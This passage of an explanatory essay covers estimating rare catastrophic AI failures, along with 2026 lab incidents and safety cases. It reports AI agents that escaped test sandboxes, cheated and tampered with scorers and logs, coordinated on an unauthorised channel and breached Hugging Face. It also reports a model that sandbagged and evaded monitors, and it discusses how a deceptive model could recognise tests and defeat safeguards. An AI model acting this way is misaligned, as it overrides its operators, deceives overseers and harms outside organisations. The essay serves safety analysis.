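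Other researchers are trying to avoid building an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers from the original model and repeatedly moves computing power to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, which would help developers see what they need to fix. Its test behaviours are text patterns related to problems such as profanity or switching languages, which are very different from an agent taking over a network. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, February 2026) described the field as "still in its infancy". The field has moved quickly since, but nobody appears to have published a verified one-in-a-billion estimate for a leading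 commercial model.

### Estimating a failure nobody can find

Importance sampling only works if testers can make the failure happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, looked for a method that doesn't need an example of the failure.

In their alternative, activation extrapolation, researchers record a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to it, and calculate how much of that distribution falls in the region where the model would produce the unwanted output. In the better of their two versions, they split each recording into two parts and combine every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 recordings into more than 4 billion artificial ones, including some very rare combinations.

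Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on very small models with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was a particular next word or word fragment, which the model produced for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each approach only about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling did best, followed by the better form of activation extrapolation. The simpler form barely beat giving the same estimate for every output. One likely source of error is that the method combines the parts freely, which assumes they are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method only makes them uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

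Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth pursuing, and they illustrate why with a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit result, so importance sampling would find no such input. But the probability of that result can be estimated as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger could pose the same problem.

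### An early attempt to remove rare failures

Developers can also train a model on the failures that testers find, which is called adversarial training. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, hoped this could make a model almost perfectly reliable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. They built a filter for a story-writing program and tried to make it block every sentence in which a character got hurt.

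Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the filter missed, using a tool that suggested words to change, and the researchers retrained the filter on these examples. Afterwards, contractors using the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. But on ordinary story text, the original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, about 1 in 1,200. The researchers had collected and labelled about 100,000 passages for this test, and the sample was still too small to tell whether the filter had improved.

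In September 2022 the team published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which Ziegler (2022) wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the first announcement had been too positive. Training had not reduced the rate of failures on random text. In about 40 minutes, a colleague wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, but the filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

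Ziegler suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style instead of injuries. He didn't rule out adversarial training, because the team had used small models, retrained them too rarely and collected mostly borderline examples. But a longer search time alone was poor evidence of reliability.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more representative by using real user prompts. OpenAI already compares models by having them continue real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well this method predicts behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

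When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in those categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many hardly changed.

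The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

The simulation can't reliably find very rare failures, because it still samples conversations directly. The researchers set out to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, which is what the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 clean trials. A problem just below that level would appear about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have less than a 10% chance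 of including it.

### A model that waits for real use

All these calculations become unreliable if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. More tests then provide no evidence about how it behaves outside them.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A deceptive model could use the same clues to behave well only when tested. If it recognised 99% of 10,000 tests, only 100 would show how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the tests would put no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

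Importance sampling can miss a model that behaves well until a particular situation arises. Its estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaviour on a test prompt could be correct, even though the model would misbehave half the time in that situation.

Replayed conversations are useful because GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as often as it did real conversations. They give good evidence of whether a model would misbehave in everyday chats, but much weaker evidence of whether it would wait to misbehave until it had access to a data centre, since old conversations with less capable models contain few opportunities of that kind.

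Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every situation it might encounter at least a small probability. Researchers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action on an input drawn from that distribution. They would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could never satisfy it by accident, and an estimation method that worked on large models. Even then, a model might act catastrophically only when its input contains something testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. Testers couldn't find that failure by searching, so Wu and Hilton want estimates that don't require an example of the failure.

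### Many small failures or one decisive failure

Statistics work well for failures that happen often and do limited harm. If a model gives false information in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, a lab can count the cases, fix the cause and check whether the rate falls. If the lab forecasts the rate wrongly, the mistake is embarrassing, but the lab learns from it.

A failure that ends human control cannot be undone, so a lab needs to know the probability that it happens even once. Suppose a lab wants that probability to stay below 1% over a billion uses, each with the same independent risk. The risk per use would have to be below 1 in 100 billion, which is one hundredth the probability of the rarest events that Yang and colleagues checked. Showing this by direct testing would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

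Copies of a model also share their flaws, which makes an average failure rate misleading. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disobeying their operators, the lab should expect one disobedient copy, and the others could help to catch it. If the copies all share a hidden flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing, the expected number is still one, but either none of them disobey or they all do at once. The second case is far more dangerous, especially if the copies monitor each other.

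A decisive failure may also depend on a single opportunity, such as the first time a model has enough access to copy itself beyond its developer's reach. The model's behaviour on past tasks is weak evidence of what it would do then. An estimate should instead draw on evidence about whether the model could use the opportunity, whether it would try to, and what would stop it.

Ziegler makes a more hopeful point about such cases. The Redwood filter often failed because it didn't understand the story, but taking over a data centre requires skilled, deliberate action. A model without that goal is very unlikely to do it by mistake, so its chance of decisive failure could be far lower than its rate of ordinary errors. For the same reason, a low rate of ordinary errors provides little reassurance if the model does have that goal.

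Developers can make a decisive failure easier to study by ensuring that no single action can cause one. If an agent needs separate permission to reach the internet, copy its files and use more computing power, an early attempt to bypass one of these barriers may appear as a minor incident that staff can investigate. This works if the model acts carelessly or too soon, but a model could also avoid every minor incident by waiting until it can get past all the barriers at once.

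## Incidents and release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several labs broke out of their test environments, and OpenAI's agents hacked another company. None of these incidents approached OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they are the closest thing AI developers have to a record of failure, and they tested the rules that labs had written for hypothetical dangers.

### Scoring a near miss

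Nuclear engineers also have to judge the chance of a disaster that has hardly ever happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies accident precursors, events that could have led to a serious reactor accident if more had gone wrong. Its analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark as broken whatever really broke, and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too:

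score = P(damage to the reactor core, given the failures that really happened)

An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the analysts scored the event at about 6 in 1,000.

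Analysts can also add the scores together. Suppose a group of plants runs for a combined 1,000 years and has one event that scores 1 in 100 and ten that score 1 in 1,000. The total is 0.02, which suggests about one damaged core in every 50,000 years of operation. If the analysts knew only that no core had been damaged in 1,000 years, then by the 3/n rule the rate could be as high as 1 in 330 a year. Analysts can therefore learn much more from near misses than from a clean record.

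That information is useful only if it reaches the people who need it. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators noticed in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open eighteen months later. They misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

AI labs have no equivalent of the reactor model, and until recently they did not routinely collect near misses. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations.

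### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had left off some of the safeguards that protect its products because it wanted to find out what the models could do. The models, running as agents, were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and searched other companies' computers for help with the test.

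OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the company's technical report to list what the agents reached.

| Whose systems | What the agents did |
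|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Other outside services | Got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at a service that OpenAI did not name |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool |

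OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident harmed outsiders, but the harm was of a kind that a company can repair.

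OpenAI had been getting warnings for weeks before the breach. Its agents first left messages for each other on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team saw signs of both that month. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it in May. This failure to pass on a warning closely resembles the case of the valve at Davis-Besse.

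The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and shut it down on its own. The company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the agents had first reached the internet.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a combination of four tendencies: the agents cheated to get a better score, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Training had probably made these tendencies worse. In one training run, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a high reward.

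METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel.

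The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. They had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

These agents were only pursuing a high score, whereas most threat models for loss of control start with a model whose aims conflict with its operators' aims. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is mildly reassuring about the models' aims but less so about safety, because a persistent model with a badly chosen task can carry out a serious intrusion without being hostile.

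Some agents judged the activity unethical and left. Another recognised that it had no permission to attack an outside company, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The incident was milder than the previous section's worst case, in which a hidden flaw makes every copy of a model misbehave at once, but the agents that declined to take part didn't prevent the attack.

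OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it "might be the last one we get".

### How near was it to a catastrophe?

A nuclear analyst would ask what else had to go wrong for the incident to become severe. The models had the capability, they made the attempt and the safeguards failed. The only remaining term in the first section's formula is the chance that the damage reaches severe size, and in this incident the damage stayed small.

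That term can be split into further steps. Here are two invented sets of estimates.

| What else had to happen | Worried analyst | Relaxed analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get into a system that many lives or a large part of the economy depends on | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| They disable or damage it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Nobody restores it in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Score | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

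The first analyst has found a significant precursor by nuclear standards, and the second has found a fairly routine one. Nuclear analysts can reduce this kind of disagreement because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody knows how often an AI agent searching for test answers would end up in a hospital's network, or what it would do there.

The exercise is still worth doing because it shows which facts would matter. Both analysts would raise their scores if agents had already entered government or industrial systems, and lower them if agents reliably stopped when they realised a system was important. An incident log that recorded such details would be far more useful than a count of incidents.

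### Other incidents and the California lawsuit

OpenAI wasn't the only lab with this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also said its models had hacked real systems before release. Models had probably become good enough at hacking that ordinary test environments no longer contained them, since three companies are unlikely to have made the same freak mistake independently.

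OpenAI had a second escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the summer, the same kind of access had continued for weeks before anyone understood what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring had improved, but its containment had failed again after two months of work on it.

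On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company created a public nuisance, and that it engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had told the public. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had found.

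IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure counts cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. "Lost control" seems to cover much milder events than the loss of control that labs fear, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing.

A bare count of incidents can mislead because their precursor scores can differ widely. If 79 of the incidents scored 1 in a million and the other scored 1 in 100, that one would account for more than 99% of the total score. A count can also mislead because a company that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't monitor them.

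Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the July breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them without proper oversight, in an environment the models could exploit. The missed warnings support his claim about the lack of oversight. California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order would matter much more than those fines.

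### Precautions taken without proof

The first big release decisions concerned biology and came before any of these incidents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required extra protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In the small planning trial described earlier, people with the model's help had scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic wasn't sure that the model could help that significantly, but it could no longer rule it out. It therefore made the model harder to steal and added filters to block help with such weapons.

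OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having reached its High threshold in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In June it had said that its models were approaching this threshold and had set out the safeguards it was preparing. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had already warned in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that criminals might be able to misuse any company's leading models.

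All three decisions went further than the evidence required, and may have guarded against a danger that did not yet exist. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested leading models from the summer of 2025 and found no significant benefit from using them, though it could have missed a large one. Both labs released their models on schedule, and the safeguards mainly inconvenienced a small number of legitimate biologists and security researchers. Because the precautions required little sacrifice from the labs, they are weak evidence of what a lab would do if caution meant giving up a product.

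In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's written policy had no cyber threshold and did not require this restriction. The episode is therefore better evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's leaders at the time than about the value of the policy.

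### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best test so far of a written rule, because OpenAI had decided years earlier what it would do with such a model. Under its 2025 framework, it had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described its response in several posts, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

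| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or announced | What work went on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent | Work on Astra that already met the new controls |
| 18 August | It gave details of the monitoring and said it would revise its framework | Some training and testing, while many other tasks and the largest training run stayed on hold |
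| 28 August | It judged that the new requirements for the largest run were in place | That run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted | Public use |

The evidence behind the rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Some of those problems might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

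A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit flaws of every severity in many critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities is close to the first criterion. OpenAI reported demonstrations on only a few systems, so it appears to have cautiously given the rating without waiting for proof on many.

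#### What did OpenAI specify?

By 18 August OpenAI required detectors to run on every fragment of text a model produced during the monitored work and to pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. The company also required enough isolation that a single break-in wouldn't give a model access to the internet.

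On 1 September OpenAI stated that the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the worst attacks, and had to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It also published results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

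These are large improvements, but OpenAI's announcements don't give the scores required to pass, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is good enough. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one got past the refusals. OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, so the overall risk depends on how well they all work together.

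The zero in the second row doesn't rule out a low true rate. With 300 independent tests, it would still be compatible with a rate of 1 in 100. OpenAI also designed the test around the July breach while it was training its models to avoid that kind of behaviour. Astra might do worse in a situation that looks different, as happened with the models that behaved well until someone mentioned fish.

The result hardest to reconcile with the release concerns monitoring, which OpenAI was relying on to catch what alignment training missed. OpenAI reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI responds that Astra did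 this under instruction and that it misbehaved less than Sol in ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags indicate better behaviour only if the monitors still detect misbehaviour as well as before, and OpenAI had found that this ability was weakening. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result on the day of the release.

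#### Did OpenAI keep its rule?

OpenAI arguably followed the rule in its framework. It restricted work the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, before it was sure. It allowed only work that met the new controls, and it had stated its requirements by the time it formally rated the model Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown as something the framework required. The rule does not specify how detailed the standard must be or where OpenAI must publish it.

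A stricter reading would start from the passage where the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it had six months' notice that the next level was coming. It had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it didn't. It then slowed development but did not halt it.

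This reader would also say that OpenAI never wrote a standard, which people could have used to judge the next model. OpenAI described what it had done for Astra and concluded that this was enough. On 29 September, almost four weeks after the release, it published guidelines for training models safely and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

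OpenAI probably followed the letter of its rule, but the stricter reader is right that the rule achieved less than its wording suggested. The company that must halt also decides when it has specified enough to start again, so a halt can last only days, although the word suggests a long stop while experts settle what safe development would require. In this case, 25 days passed between the first warning and the formal rating, and the release followed two days later.

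OpenAI first gave the released model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt innocent work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Delaying access creates a safety risk as well as a commercial loss, since a defender without access may leave a flaw open to an attacker using another company's model.

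### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's longest training pauses followed incidents. After the July breach, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research systems. It kept the largest run on hold until 28 August. In response to the September escape, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. The 2025 framework has no rule on how long to pause after an incident, so the company chose the length itself in both cases.

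OpenAI says the summer's work brought "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure. It says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a substantial and continuing expense.

The two pauses add up to 25 days. The AI Security Institute calculated that task length doubles every 4.2 months, so a complete halt would have set OpenAI back by about a fifth of a doubling. The actual delay was shorter because some work continued. A delay of this size is large for a company in a race but gives society little extra time to prepare.

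OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, and OpenAI shelved the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

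Here an alignment result kept a finished product off the market, although the framework's thresholds are about capability. This is the clearest sign in this period that alignment research can change a commercial decision. By December OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. OpenAI had lost one version of the product and a few weeks of sales. It had not lowered its release standard very far, if at all, though outsiders can't be sure because it hasn't published that standard.

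### Prevention or damage control?

People who think these programmes work can point to models that companies restricted, delayed or withheld. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra may have been the first model a leading lab publicly slowed because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI made that decision in response to tests, before Astra had hurt anyone, which is how preparedness programmes are meant to work.

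But it is hard to credit the rule alone for the slowdown, which OpenAI announced 17 days after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The company was under intense scrutiny, and a second incident would have badly damaged it. Nobody knows whether it would have been as careful with Astra if there had been no incident in July.

Critics can point out that before the breach OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. When it later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result somewhat overstates how well the new system would have done, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot that behaviour. Even so, it suggests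 that a precaution available to OpenAI would have prevented the harm. In both July and September, OpenAI made its biggest changes after something had gone wrong.

The breach also happened during testing, which the rules largely did not cover. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a model rated High goes on sale, and safeguards against misalignment before staff use a cyber-capable High model on a large scale. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and the research model was of similar size. Neither was on sale in the form that OpenAI was testing, and it is debatable whether a test counts as large-scale internal use. Preparedness staff had treated tests as a way to measure danger. But testers need to remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, so a capability test can be one of the riskiest things a lab does with it.

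The record supports the limited claim that the programmes changed what companies released when a model came close to a threshold set in advance. They did much worse where nobody had set a threshold, and the labs then relied on luck and on Hugging Face's own security staff. In every case, the company that built the model also decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

None of this shows whether the programmes have prevented a catastrophe. No one has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, but that may be because the filters stopped someone, because nobody tried, or because the models were not good enough to help. The forecasters quoted earlier put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% with capable models, and at 0.4% if DNA screening and stronger safeguards are added. The chance of eighteen months without such an epidemic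 would be about 98% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the absence of one since May 2025 is very weak evidence for either case over the other.

The public record is also lopsided. It includes models that labs delayed and incidents that labs disclosed or outsiders discovered, but it would omit a case where a lab wrongly decided that a model needed no extra safeguards and no harm followed. Labs can count the accounts they ban and the requests they block, but most of the people behind them would never have hurt anyone, and a blocked request rarely shows whether the person who sent it would have.

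## Safety cases and risk reports

A lab deciding whether to release a model may have test scores, forecasts, alignment experiments and a list of past incidents, and someone has to judge what this evidence shows as a whole. Engineers in dangerous industries present this judgement in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Other industries followed after a series of accidents, when critics said that companies were following design rules without asking whether their systems were safe.

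Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The claim is the standard of safety that the system is supposed to meet.
- The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.
- The evidence includes test results, expert opinions and records of past use.
- The setting covers who will use the system, for what, and with which safeguards.

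Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A developer also has to justify its safety framework, not just show that it followed it. If the framework allows the release of any model below a certain threshold, the developer has to explain why those models are safe.

In their example, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if a model has at least a 1-in-10-million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, confirming directly that a model's risk is below that threshold would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Their imaginary developer instead argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about Astra and cyberattacks. For models with much more dangerous abilities, a developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's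 good behaviour, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to make that kind of argument reliably.

### A short safety case

Here is an invented safety case for the claim that a model will not copy itself to a computer outside the company. It covers three months of programming work by the company's own staff in a sandbox without internet access.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
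|---|---|
| 1. The model rarely or never tries to copy itself | Monitors flagged no attempts in 10,000 earlier tasks |
| 2. If it tried, the sandbox would probably stop it | Testers spent two weeks trying to break out and failed |
| 3. If it got past the sandbox, monitors would alert staff | Monitors caught 95 of 100 attempts that staff had staged |
| 4. Staff could then stop it in time | In drills, staff shut the model down within ten minutes |

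Step 3 is the weakest. The staged attempts show that monitors can catch the tricks staff thought of, but a capable model might find others. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. If step 3 fails, step 1 is in doubt too, because the company can know that the model hasn't tried to escape only if its monitors would have noticed an attempt.

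The company could improve its monitors or change the setting, for example by keeping the model's files on machines that the model couldn't reach, so that much less depended on the monitors. It would also need a new safety case if the model changed. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a case should allow in advance for a year of better prompting and software and a limited amount of extra training, and then expire.

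### When safeguards fail together

Layers of protection help much less if they fail together. Suppose a model makes 1,000 harmful attempts against three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, only one attempt gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But suppose a shared cause defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time:

share that gets through = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

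About 51 attempts now get through, and ordinary improvements to the safeguards hardly help.

| Safeguards | Attempts that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, with no shared cause of failure | 1 |
| Three, with a 5% shared cause | 51 |
| Four, with a 5% shared cause that defeats them all | 50 |
| Three that each fail only 1 time in 100, with a 5% shared cause | 50 |
| The original three, with the shared cause cut to 1% | 11 |

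The lab would gain much more from looking for a shared cause of failure than from perfecting each safeguard. To find one, testers need to see whether the safeguards fail together, which testing them one at a time won't show.

A capable misaligned model could be such a cause. It could pass the alignment tests by recognising them, keep its plan out of the reasoning that monitors read, and find a flaw in the sandbox. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may have the same aims. In that case, "5% of the time" would mean a 1-in-20 chance that the lab has built a model that can succeed on nearly every attempt, rather than that one attempt in 20 succeeds.

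OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It uses sandboxes, separate virtual machines and a barrier around the whole computing cluster, and has teams of its strongest models attack the system to find weaknesses. This is a good way to look for shared flaws, since the attackers are about as skilled as the models OpenAI wants to contain. But misaligned attackers could withhold what they found.

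In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. Its first report, in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harm that a misaligned model does from inside an organisation that uses it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described this report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. Anthropic then wrote a report for Claude Opus 4.6 that covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as well as deliberate sabotage. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company assessed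 its models together and built the sabotage argument from numbered claims, starting with its experience of earlier models.

The August 2026 edition covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall.

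The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the argument claim by claim. Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, including doing poor work on safety research, hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and running where nobody is watching. Anthropic then splits misalignment into three kinds and asks how likely each is, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely safeguards are to fail against it.

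| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nobody intervened | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
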